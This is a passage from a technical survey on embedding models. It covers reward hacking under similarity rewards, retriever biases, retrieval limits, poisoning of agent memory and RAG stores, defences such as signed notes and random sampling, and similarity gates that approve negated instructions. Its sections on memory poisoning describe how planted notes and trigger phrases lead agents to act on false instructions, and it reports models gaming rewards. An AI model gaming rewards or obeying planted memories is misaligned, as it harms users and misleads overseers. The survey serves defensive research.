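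The embedding's contribution is uncertain. In single runs, accuracy was 52.0% when agreement was based only on embeddings and 52.8% when it was based only on shared words. Results varied by about 2 points between seeds, so neither is clearly better. A reward from a language-model judge, GPT-5 mini, gave 51.8%. That run took almost 22 hours and cost $42.97, while RoAR took just over 11 hours and had no fees.

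Other researchers have used similarity for the opposite purpose. DRA-GRPO, one of the methods in the comparison, encourages variety by giving more weight to solutions that differ from the rest. An unusual solution may contain a clever idea or a mistake, and a similarity score cannot distinguish the two. Son and colleagues acknowledge that several solutions can share an error and still earn a high agreement reward.

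### Can a model exploit an embedding reward?

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns more reward by doing something its developers did not want. *Multi-Reward Hacking* quotes a more precise definition, under which a reward is "hackable" if one version of a model can earn more of it than another while doing worse on the true goal. Almost any imperfect score meets this condition, so the practical issue is whether training leads a model to behave this way.

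Clear evidence requires measuring both the reward and the true goal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured both, though its reward came from a program that accepts or rejects answers without using embeddings. During training, the share of answers the program accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

Few comparable measurements exist for embedding rewards. The closest is in *DP-RFT* (2026), which trains a model to write synthetic text resembling a private collection. The method combines a reward for embedding similarity with another meant to prevent hacking. In a test on medical text, removing the second reward made the synthetic text more similar to the private collection but notably worsened results on later tasks, for both models tested. The test left out the random noise that the method otherwise adds for privacy, so noise does not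 explain the decline.

Krishnan and Evans (2025) report a more dramatic failure whose cause is less clear. In *RLNVR*, they trained a small model to write social media posts, using all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to reward similarity to past popular posts. After about 100 training steps, all eight posts in each group were identical, consisting of the article's title followed by its link. Krishnan and Evans call this reward hacking, but their sample rewards did not rise as the posts began to converge, averaging 0.36 both then and early in training. The reward also included penalties for repetition and other faults, which could have pushed the model towards a formula that avoided them. They add that identical posts produce no update, but this only explains why the model kept writing them once it had started. The embedding may still have contributed, since a headline probably resembles successful posts about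 the same article.

The Tibetan experiments had a related problem. Without the reward for staying in one language, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The embedding model was trained to give translations similar vectors, so it should penalise the mixture only slightly. However, Zhang and colleagues report only one result without the language reward, from a run that also used BLEU. That run ended with an embedding similarity of just 0.23, so mixing languages did not lead to a high score there.

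Repetitive output can have causes other than the embedding. In *BERT as a Teacher* (2020), 40% of sentences in the training data contained direct speech, but a reward based on token embeddings raised the share in the model's output to 95%. A reward based on matching word sequences raised it to 99%, and the paper attributes much of the problem to the training algorithm.

Models have exploited other similarity scores in more obvious ways. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that listed many emotions because each extra word improved its chance of matching the correct label, so the researchers added a length penalty. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues used a language model to compare a system's criticisms with those written by people. They avoided rewarding recall, the share of human criticisms the system found, because it tended to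 cause reward hacking. GRM-LLaMA-3B, the large reward model in the PrefBERT comparison, had a similar weakness. By step 60, the model trained with it was writing answers of the maximum length, which GPT-4 rated highly but people disliked.

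## How retrievers choose what a language model reads

A trained language model has no access to a company's private files or to news from after its training. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, supplies such text when someone asks a question. A program splits the documents into passages, embeds each passage and stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the retriever embeds it, runs a nearest-neighbour search and copies the top few passages into the language model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. Many agents fetch notes from their own memory in the same way, and these can include notes that an attacker has planted there.

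If a passage given to the language model contains an error and the passage that would correct it ranks too low to be included, the correction cannot affect the answer. Researchers therefore judge retrievers largely by recall, the share of relevant documents that a search returns. If a question has two relevant documents and the top ten results contain one of them, recall at 10 is 50%.

### What raises a document's score

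*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) measured how features other than the answer affect a document's score. The researchers used Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked individual facts, such as the publisher of a video game, and the sentences that state them. They turned each fact into a question with a template and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect, with 250 questions for each comparison. In the pairs below, both documents contain the answer.

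| Feature | Higher-scoring document | Lower-scoring document |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The answer sentence alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article |
| Position | The answer sentence at the start | The answer sentence at the end |
| Repetition | The answer sentence and two others that repeat the subject's name | The answer sentence and two others without the name |
| Wording | The subject's name as it appears in the question | Another form of the same name |

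Pooling probably explains the effect of length, because sentences about other topics dilute the one that answers the question. Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 failed searches and found that a long document had contributed to 33.

Another comparison replaced the answer sentence with a different sentence about the same subject. Most retrievers scored the document with the answer higher, but this effect was often less consistent than the effects of length, position or wording. Contriever, a Meta model trained without relevance labels, tended to score the document with the answer lower.

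The researchers then combined several of these features. One document gave the subject's name twice and added a sentence that mentioned the subject without answering the question. The other had the answer sentence in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated article. The six main retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. Two models that need more computing resources did little better. ColBERT v2, which keeps a vector for every token, reached 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, with 8 billion parameters, reached 8.0%.

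These figures don't describe ordinary searches, because few real documents have one useful sentence among eight about something else or repeat a name as the foil does. On Natural Questions, a standard test with about 2.7 million passages, the best of the same retrievers had a recall at 10 of 75%. The foil test is better evidence of what a spammer could achieve by writing pages to suit the retriever.

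Fayyaz and colleagues measured the effect on answers by giving documents directly to two OpenAI models. With the document that contained the answer, GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time and GPT-4o mini 88.0%. With the foil, the models were about as accurate as with no document. The researchers then added a false answer to the foil, for example naming Electronic Arts instead of Ubisoft as a game's publisher. Five of the six retrievers always ranked this poisoned document above the correct one, and the sixth did so 98.8% of the time. The paper's abstract reports that performance dropped 34% compared with no document, and its experiments link that drop to the false answer. The retriever is therefore only part of the problem, since the language model also followed a false statement rather than what it had learned in training.

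### Machine-written text

Early studies found that retrievers rank text written by language models above human text with the same meaning, an effect known as source bias. If this were true of all retrievers, RAG systems would increasingly give language models the output of other language models. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the bias depends on how developers train the retriever.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced the original finding with four retrievers trained on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. On a set of scientific claims, the original Contriever, which lacked this training, ranked the relevant human-written passage first for 27.7% of claims and a language model's rewrite of it first for 22.7%. The version trained on MS MARCO ranked the human passage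 first for 24.0% and the rewrite first for 31.0%. Other retrievers without this training leaned towards human text on one dataset and machine text on another. The MS MARCO version's gap was smaller when measured over the top five results, which is closer to what a RAG system uses.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text on every dataset, although some differences were small enough to be chance. General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE favoured human-written text on 12. The machine-written passages were often shorter, but the five relevance-trained retrievers still favoured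 them after the researchers made them longer than the human-written ones.

Huang and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data. Passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection, and so does machine-written text. But fluency alone can't explain much. The correlation between a passage's score and how unpredictable its text is to a language model was between −0.033 and −0.021, so unpredictability accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Xion and Nejdl likewise found that predictability matched relevance about as often as it would by chance.

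The embeddings provide stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues found that the average shift from irrelevant to relevant passages pointed in a similar direction to the shift from human-written to machine-written ones. Removing that direction from the embeddings reduced the bias, and so did choosing training examples in which relevant and irrelevant passages were similar in style. As with the web-page quality filters, much of the bias seems to come from the labels. These retrievers date from 2024 or earlier, so newer embedding models may behave differently.

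### Combinations that no query can return

The geometry of embeddings also limits which documents a retriever can return together. Suppose four documents have two-dimensional embeddings, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1). For a query at (0.8, 0.6), their scores are 0.8, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.6, so the top two are A and B. No query can return A and C as the top two, because their scores are always opposites. One of them is therefore zero or less, while either B or D scores at least zero. The same is true of B and D.

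Moving the four documents around the circle doesn't help, because the two nearest to any query are always neighbours, and only four of the six possible pairs are neighbours. With a third number, the documents can be placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where a query halfway between any two corners returns exactly those two.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version. Suppose there are n documents, and every possible set of k of them has to be the top result for some query. They also require a margin: the lowest-scoring relevant document must beat the highest-scoring irrelevant one by at least 2γ. If C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, the number of values d in each vector must satisfy

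d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof uses the fact that two queries with different correct sets must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around these queries therefore don't overlap, and a space of d dimensions has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them.

The paper's first version used a bound without a margin. That bound depends only on k, so adding documents never makes it stricter. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that 2k + 1 numbers are always enough if any difference in score counts, however small. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, also prove that the size needed without a margin doesn't depend on the number of documents. But these embeddings can rely on tiny differences in score. For pairs drawn from 46 documents, an analysis of the five-number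 construction guarantees a margin of only about one hundred-millionth, which rounding could erase.

With a more practical gap of 0.2 between relevant and irrelevant scores, a collection of a million documents needs at least 12 numbers per vector for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 3,296 for sets of a thousand. Current models produce vectors of a few hundred to about 4,000 numbers, so the theorem hardly restricts systems that need only a few relevant passages. Wang and colleagues show that in a large collection the gap for sets of k documents can't exceed about 1/√k at any vector size. A gap of 0.2 is therefore impossible for sets of more than about 25 documents, which makes the theorem's largest figures hard to interpret.

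Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that vectors can achieve nearly the largest possible margin with a size that grows in proportion to k and to the logarithm of the number of documents. Going from a million documents to a billion therefore raises the required size by only about half, which helps explain why vectors of around 1,000 numbers work for very large collections.

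### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a set of 50,000 short profiles of invented people and the things they like. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, such as quokkas, and exactly two profiles are correct. The correct pairs include nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 profiles. The other 49,954 profiles are never correct, and a smaller version of LIMIT leaves them out.

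| Retriever | Recall at 2, 46 profiles | Recall at 2, 50,000 profiles | Recall at 100, 50,000 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic L | 19.4% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 19.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embedding | 33.7% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Promptriever | 54.3% | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (a vector per token) | 83.5% | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 97.8% | 85.7% | 93.6% |

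The first four are ordinary embedding models with one vector per text, and they do badly at a task that a person could do with a search box. Vector size can't be the main reason. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, 12 numbers per vector were enough for the 46 profiles, and these models use at least 1,024. Recall also falls sharply when the irrelevant profiles are added, although the queries and their correct answers stay the same.

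S and colleagues attribute part of this collapse to chance, because each extra document is another opportunity for an irrelevant text to get a high score. They saw a milder drop on real data, where adding a million MS MARCO passages to a collection of scientific abstracts lowered recall at 10 by roughly 20%.

Researchers disagree about whether LIMIT is hard because its long lists of likes differ from the models' training text. Weller and colleagues rejected this explanation because a model they trained on similar examples reached a recall at 10 of 2.8%. S and colleagues raised recall at 10 from about 1% to about 40% with their own training and concluded that the explanation was correct, though recall on MS MARCO fell by more than 40% after that training.

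In an October 2026 retest, *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues separated the index from the query encoder, the part of the system that embeds the question. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these vectors achieved a recall of 95% or more, even when the document vectors came from DistilBERT, a small older encoder. Vectors from real query encoders rarely exceeded 50% recall and often fell below 25%.

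Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a recent and much larger model, did not close this gap. After it was trained on BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, its recall was 98.2% on the training questions and 24.5% on new ones. On LIMIT, it learned the training queries perfectly and reached 6.8% on the rest.

The 95% figure is an upper bound that perhaps no encoder can reach, because the researchers chose each query vector knowing the answers. They also prove that a good query encoder can exist even when no method that learns only from averages over its training data can find it. Such methods include common forms of neural network training under certain conditions. The task in the proof is artificial, and an algorithm that works from individual examples solves it quickly. Still, the experiments suggest that on most current benchmarks the main difficulty is turning a question into the right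 vector. Some failures may also be predictable. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that common retrievers systematically miss documents about particular entities, and that small classifiers can identify these blind spots.

### Rerankers, keywords, more vectors and more searches

A reranker reads the question and a candidate document together, so it doesn't depend on a vector computed before anyone asked the question. When Weller and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries at once, it answered every query correctly. Reading every document in a large collection for each question would take far too much computation, so developers usually rerank only a short list from a less computationally demanding retriever. A reranker can move a buried answer up that list but can't recover a document missing from it. In the full LIMIT test, Promptriever's top 100 results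 contained 18.9% of the correct profiles, so even a perfect reranker could find no more than that.

Keyword search takes little compute and handles exact names well. BM25, the standard method, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It fails when the query and the document use different words for the same thing. After Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3's embedding model. According to VentureBeat, they recommend hybrid search, which combines keyword and embedding results. Hybrid search requires a second index and a rule for merging the two rankings. It probably offers little protection against a foil that repeats the subject's name, since such a foil should score well with both methods.

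Multi-vector models, also called late-interaction models, skip the pooling step and keep a vector for every token. The score of a document D for a query Q is

score(Q, D) = Σ max (q · p)

where the sum runs over the query's token vectors q, and the maximum is over the document's token vectors p. In LIMIT, the vector for "quokkas" in the query can match the one for "quokkas" in a profile directly, whereas an ordinary embedding has to blend all of a person's likes into one vector. After training, GTE-ModernColBERT reached 99.8% recall on new LIMIT queries in Wikum and colleagues' test.

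In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prove that for some tasks a single vector must grow exponentially with the number of conditions in a query, while a multi-vector representation grows much more slowly. Their construction is far from practical, since two conditions already require vectors of about 770 million numbers. For experiments more relevant to real systems, they built ANDOR, a shopping test whose queries combine several requirements, each with alternatives, such as a jacket that is red or blue and also wool or cotton. Multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector models before training on the task, and about twice as high afterwards. The gap remained in a model that produces both kinds of embedding from the same network.

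The main drawback of keeping a vector for each token is storage. At 128 numbers per token, a 500-token document takes up 64,000 numbers, instead of the thousand or so in an ordinary embedding. Comparing documents also takes more computation. *NeoMME* (2026) lists several methods that reduce either storage or computation, such as merging similar token vectors. Extra vectors don't remove the other biases, as ColBERT v2's 7.6% on the foil test shows.

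An agent can also search again with different words, which could help when a document uses another form of a name. It can split a question with several conditions into simpler searches and combine the results. Each search adds delay and cost, and the agent needs a reason to continue. It has one if it retrieves a foil with no answer, but not if it retrieves a poisoned document with a plausible false answer. Rewording would not help much on LIMIT either, because the queries are already as simple as they can be. The choice of retriever still matters for agents. Agarwal and colleagues note that multi-vector models lead BrowseComp+, a benchmark for agents that search repeatedly.

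## Poisoned entries in the memory of AI agents

Many agents store notes on past sessions and search them when a new session begins. The search often uses the same embedding models and nearest-neighbour search as an ordinary retriever. An attacker who adds a false note to the store can influence later sessions without taking part in them.

### Saving and recalling notes

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, describes agent memory with two operations. The agent searches its store at the start of session t and updates it at the end:

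cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here M is the store, x is the user's request, c is the set of notes that the search returns, and τ is the record of the session. The search ρ can be a plain embedding search. The update U varies more between systems. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested five memory systems in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. Some extract facts from a session, some write a summary, and one, Letta, saves the whole interaction. In these tests, all five used the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

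An embedding search usually returns a fixed number of notes, k, however low their scores are. If an agent has 40 notes, all about the user's job, and the user asks how long to simmer lentils, a search with k set to 15 still returns 15 of them. A minimum score would let the search return nothing, but it can be hard to choose a suitable one, as with Snowflake's model.

### Retrieval by embedding and by language model

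*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack it calls sleeper memory poisoning. A user gives an assistant a document that an attacker has tampered with, and the assistant saves a false note about the user. The note has no effect until it is retrieved in a later conversation. The researchers separately measured whether the assistant saves the note, whether a retriever later returns it, and whether the assistant then acts on it.

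The retrieval stage used 200 notes about a user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 notes with instructions for an agent's work. It paired half of each set with later requests on a related topic and half with unrelated requests. One retriever, OpenAI's open language model GPT-OSS-20B, read the request and all the stored memories and picked the useful ones. The other, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, returned the 5 or 15 memories closest to the request, with no minimum similarity score. The table shows how often each retriever returned the planted note. It gives ranges across six assistants because each words its notes differently.

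| Planted note | Later request | Language model | Embedding, top 5 | Embedding, top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference or belief | Related | 90–95% | 90–92% | 97–99% |
| Preference or belief | Unrelated | 3–8% | 3–6% | 34–44% |
| Work instruction | Related | 94–98% | 100% | 100% |
| Work instruction | Unrelated | 13–19% | 98–99% | 99% |

When the request was related to the planted note, both retrievers returned it at least 90% of the time. Retrievers are meant to return relevant notes, and a false note about a user's favourite drink is relevant to a question about drinks, but neither retriever could check whether the note was true.

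For unrelated requests and notes about preferences, the embedding model was about as selective as the language model when it returned five memories, but much less selective when it returned 15. Pulipaka and colleagues had enlarged the store to between 40 and 60 memories for the embedding test, so a random ranking would put the planted note in the top 15 about 25% to 38% of the time, and in the top 5 about 8% to 13% of the time. Most of the unwanted retrieval when 15 memories are returned happens because 15 is a quarter or more of the store.

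Reducing k did not help with planted work instructions, which the embedding model placed in the top five for nearly every unrelated request. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between such instructions and the requests people make of agents. The "unrelated" requests were themselves work tasks, taken from other simulated workspaces. The extra memories came from PersistBench, a collection of memories about users. If most of those were personal, the planted note may have been the only one that looked like a work instruction, and in a store full of real work notes it would have more competition for the top five. The comparison with the language model is also not entirely even, because the language model had a smaller store to read.

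### How few planted entries are enough

An agent retrieves a poisoned entry if it ranks in the top k for a request, so an attacker may need only a few entries that rank highly for the requests they care about. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *AgentPoison* on three agents, for driving, answering questions and managing health records. They planted 20 entries in a store of 23,000, 4 in a store of 10,000 and 2 in a store of 700. On average, the agents retrieved planted entries in 81% of tests, and the whole attack succeeded in 63%. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. With a single planted entry, retrieval still succeeded 62% of the time.

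This attack requires more access than the sleeper attack. The attacker must be able to write to the store, and the user's request must contain a particular trigger phrase. The attacker may not need to know which embedding model the agent uses, because phrases chosen with one model often worked on others.

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that needs no trigger phrase. The researchers planted 10 records among 100 legitimate ones in the memory of a data-analysis agent and ran 12 ordinary queries. The planted records made up 9% of the store but 48% of the records retrieved (23 of 48). The test was small, and the researchers wrote the queries themselves. They also counted only what the search returned, not how often the agent followed the bad advice in the planted records.

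Srivastava and He's agent combined the top three results from keyword search with the top three from embedding search. They argue that this helps the attacker, since a planted record needs to reach the top three in only one of the two. They did not test either search alone, but *MemPoison* (2026) provides some support. In all six settings it tested on Mem0, a widely used memory system, embedding search alone led to less corruption than embedding search combined with keyword search. Hybrid search can find documents that an ordinary retriever misses, but it may also make a poisoned memory more dangerous.

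### Embedding, top-k rule, saving or trust

For related tasks, the choice of retriever had little effect on whether the sleeper attack succeeded. Pulipaka and colleagues tracked notes containing work instructions through all three stages for five assistants. With the language model as retriever, the attack succeeded in 60% to 66% of related tasks for four assistants and in 3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switching to embedding search, or giving the assistant every stored memory at once, changed each assistant's result by at most 7 percentage points.

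Whether the assistant chose to save an instruction made a much larger difference. When assistants managed their own memory, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 saved 97% of the planted work instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%, and often told the user that the document contained a suspicious request. Sonnet was less cautious about notes already in its memory. When the researchers put the planted notes there directly, it acted on them in 60% of related tasks, compared with 79% to 89% for the other five assistants. These models were current in spring 2026, and their successors may behave differently.

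Torres and colleagues also found weak controls on what agents save to memory. The five memory systems in their study stored about 98% of the planted items, and the agents acted on about 60%. Mem0 and ExpeL were exceptions at the saving stage because they rewrite information before storing it and sometimes lost the harmful part by accident.

The embedding and the top-k rule matter more for unrelated requests, but it is hard to tell how much more. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Pulipaka and colleagues estimate that the attack would succeed in 27.5% of unrelated tasks with embedding search, compared with 5% when a language model chose the memories. The higher figure assumes that Gemini would act on any retrieved note as often as it acted on the 12 or so that the language model selected, which were probably the ones that seemed most relevant. When the researchers gave Gemini every stored memory,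 which also guarantees that it sees the planted note, the attack succeeded in only 7% of unrelated tasks.

A better embedding model would not solve the main problem. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that retrieval ranks memories by similarity and never checks whether they can be trusted. The vector for "The bridge opened in 1952" contains nothing about who supplied the date. Even if an embedding represented meaning perfectly, retrieval would still return a false note in answer to a question on its subject. The source is available when the system saves the note, and the agent's last chance to question the note is when it uses it.

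### What SMSR guarantees

Most defences against memory poisoning come with test results but no guarantee. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) proposes one with a mathematical limit on the attacker's chance of success. A server adds a cryptographic signature to every note that arrives through the normal route, and the search ignores notes without a valid signature. This stops an attacker who has broken into the database but lacks the secret signing key. In Sharma's tests, it reduced the success rate of such attacks from more than 90% to zero.

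Signatures don't stop a legitimate user who plants a false note, or an agent that saves one from a document, because the server signs those notes too. The other part of the defence handles these notes by random sampling. The system retrieves the m nearest notes and draws k of them at random, and the language model answers using only those k. The system repeats this n times. A judge, also a language model, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

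If t of the m retrieved notes are planted, the chance that one sample contains none of them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k notes from m. A malicious majority requires planted notes in at least half of the samples, so its probability is at most

δ = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = ⌈n/2⌉ to n

Sharma uses five samples of five notes each. If one of 20 notes is planted, each sample has a 75% chance of avoiding it. The chance that three or more of the five samples contain it is 10.4%, which is the guaranteed upper limit on the attack's success rate. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials.

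Legitimate notes make the attack less likely to succeed by filling the other places among the m candidates. In an ordinary top-k search, they help only if they outrank the planted note, which the attacker can often prevent. Random sampling removes the advantage of a high rank, because the nearest candidate is no more likely to be sampled than the twentieth. With only 10 legitimate notes and one planted note, the limit rises to 41.5%, and the measured success rate was 37.8%.

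Two other studies show that larger memories somewhat dilute the effect of poisoned entries, even without random sampling. Chen and colleagues expanded their health-records agent's memory from four entries to 700 because nearly every attack they tried worked on the small store. *MemPoison* found that poisoned memories had less effect in larger stores, but useful memories also became harder to retrieve. Even with 500 records, the overall corruption rate was 39% to 44% when Mem0 used hybrid search.

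The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds notes. With 20 candidates, the limit is 40.2% for two planted notes and 68.4% for three. Keeping the limit below 10% requires 21 candidates for one planted note, 39 for two and 57 for three. Sharma suggests limiting how many notes each user can write and rejecting notes whose embeddings are too similar to existing ones. The similarity check could also reject a genuine correction, which may differ from the old note by a single number.

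Random sampling can also exclude useful notes. If only one of 20 candidates contains the answer, it has the same 25% chance of entering a sample as a planted note. Sharma reports that accuracy on harmless questions fell from 90% to 85%, but the standard test store had only 10 legitimate notes, so each had a 50% chance of entering a sample. A larger pool strengthens the guarantee against false answers, but it probably makes correct answers less likely when few notes contain them.

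The judge is another weak point. In the tests, each question had a known correct answer and a known malicious one. In real use, a judge that could reliably tell them apart could reject the malicious answers itself, and the vote would add little. Sharma acknowledges that an attacker might learn to write claims that fool the judge. The method also needs ten language-model calls per question instead of one. A simpler defence, modelled on an earlier system called A-MemGuard, compares the agent's answer with one produced without memory and discards the agent's answer if the two conflict. Only 3.8% of attacks succeeded against it in the same setting, though it has no guarantee. It would suit an assistant poorly if the assistant's memories are supposed to change its answers.

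### Checking content or tracking the source

Some developers try to stop agents from saving false notes. Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions that tell an assistant not to save memories based on claims in a document. With the best set of instructions, all six assistants saved 6.2% or less of the false preferences and beliefs. After the researchers adapted the attack to this defence, one assistant, Kimi K2.6, saved 64.6%.

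A plain false statement is even harder to screen out, because it may contain no suspicious instruction. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that a content screen refused none of 360 false memories. Another defence ranked memories partly by the trustworthiness of their source, but a moderately similar note from a trusted source then always outranked a note from an untrusted one, even when the agent needed the untrusted note to answer. In a test of 120 questions, the search returned none of the memories that contained the evidence, and accuracy fell to 4%. A defence like this can appear successful if researchers measure only how often attacks fail.

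Source labels can also disappear. An agent that summarises a web page may store the summary as its own work, so a later check wrongly treats the content as coming from a trusted source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proves, within its formal model, that a system must record a memory's origin when it writes the memory and keep that record through later summaries. Existing defences let through up to 68% of attacks that disguised the origin, while the paper's method stopped all of them on eight frontier models.

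*Utility Under Attack* proposes changing the top-k rule to reserve some of the k places for notes from trusted sources, instead of lowering the scores of untrusted notes. The search could still return untrusted notes, but they could not fill every place. The paper gives reasons for this design but doesn't build or test it.

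## Similarity thresholds as approval checks, and the problem of negation

A language model can ignore a misleading note that a retriever returns, but other components of agent systems act directly on a similarity score. They embed two texts, calculate the cosine similarity and treat the texts as equivalent if the score is above a threshold. The system may then approve a rewritten instruction, reuse an old answer or delete a document. Many embedding models give a sentence and its negation nearly the same vector, so such a check, or similarity gate, can approve a text that means the opposite of the one it should match.

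### Gates in agent systems

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits a drift guard from a working agent system. The guard checks whether an instruction has kept its meaning after a rewrite. It raises an alarm if 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two versions is above 0.4, so a rewrite passes if its similarity to the original is at least 0.60.

Common developer tools contain similar gates. By default, an answer grader in LlamaIndex accepts an answer if its similarity to a reference answer reaches 0.8, and a filter in LangChain treats two documents as redundant at 0.95. Semantic caches, which save a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions, often use a threshold of 0.8. Frias also searched code for likely gates, read 11 of the 36 results and found nine real gates, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

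Some agent memory systems use gates to avoid storing the same thing twice. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a gate that discards a new note if its similarity to a stored note is at least 0.92, without using a language model to check. Like the similarity check that Sharma suggests, this gate could discard a correction.

### An example with no correct threshold

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and a negation. The embedding model BGE-base gives the paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", a similarity of 0.88 to the original, while people rated the pair 0.96 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. The model gives the negated sentence, which says the DNA may not help, a higher similarity of 0.96.

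| Threshold | Paraphrase (0.88) | Negation (0.96) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Accepted | Accepted |
| 0.95 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 0.97 | Rejected | Rejected |

To accept the paraphrase and reject the negation, a threshold t would have to satisfy

0.96 < t ≤ 0.88

which no number does. At 0.95, LangChain's default, the gate accepts only the negation. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states the general rule for semantic caches: if a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that admits the right match also admits the wrong one. A training reward based on similarity would have the same problem.

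Eight of the nine models in Cao's example scored the negation higher, and the ninth gave both sentences 0.95. But models usually do better than this on close paraphrases. In a larger test, Cao used a program to negate sentences from a standard set of rated pairs. When people had rated a pair's similarity above 0.8, the models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation about 77% of the time. For looser matches, rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. Gating is also harder than this test, because one threshold has to work for every sentence.

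### What the drift guard missed

Frias tested the drift guard on 56 rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning, and it caught none of them. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug. Its similarity to the original was 0.9608.

The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewrites. Every harmful rewrite scored at least 0.832, well above the approval threshold of 0.60, so the result of 0 out of 56 could reflect just a badly chosen threshold. To check, Frias used the test answers to find the best threshold. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones approved, still reached only 0.573 on one set of rewrites and 0.550 on the other, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

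The guard did worse on changed quantities and weakened obligations than on negation. Frias measured AUROC, here the chance that a random faithful rewrite scores above a random harmful one. For negation, it was 0.43 and 0.44 on the two sets, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. It was 0.16 and 0.07 for changes to quantities or units, and 0.00 and 0.13 for weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". In the first set, every weakened instruction scored closer to its original than any faithful rewrite did, though that set had only five faithful rewrites.

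### Wording and meaning

Frias treats the failure as a problem of validity, or whether a score measures what its users think it measures. Developers use these gates to check whether two texts mean the same thing, but the score mostly reflects how much the wording has changed. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. In the audit's texts, a typical reversal had a Jaccard similarity (a measure of shared words) of about 0.72 to the original, compared with about 0.06 for a full paraphrase.

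To separate wording from meaning, Frias built a set of 20 original sentences with four variants each. Two variants kept the original's meaning and two reversed it, and each pair had one variant in similar words and one in different words. The audit compared nine encoder configurations based on seven models. All nine distinguished similar wording from different wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975. When wording was held equal, AUROC for distinguishing preserved from reversed meaning ranged from 0.44 to 0.82.

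The drift guard's encoder, Nomic-Embed-Text-v1.5 with its vectors shortened to 256 numbers, was among the weakest, scoring 0.54 on one task and 0.44 on the other. Restoring the full length hardly helped. AgentAuditor uses the same model to find similar safety records. The two strongest encoders, from the BGE and mxbai families, scored between 0.79 and 0.90 at telling reversals from paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, so their vectors contain useful information about reversal. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) similarly reports that the vectors of CLIP-type models contain information about negation that the similarity score loses.

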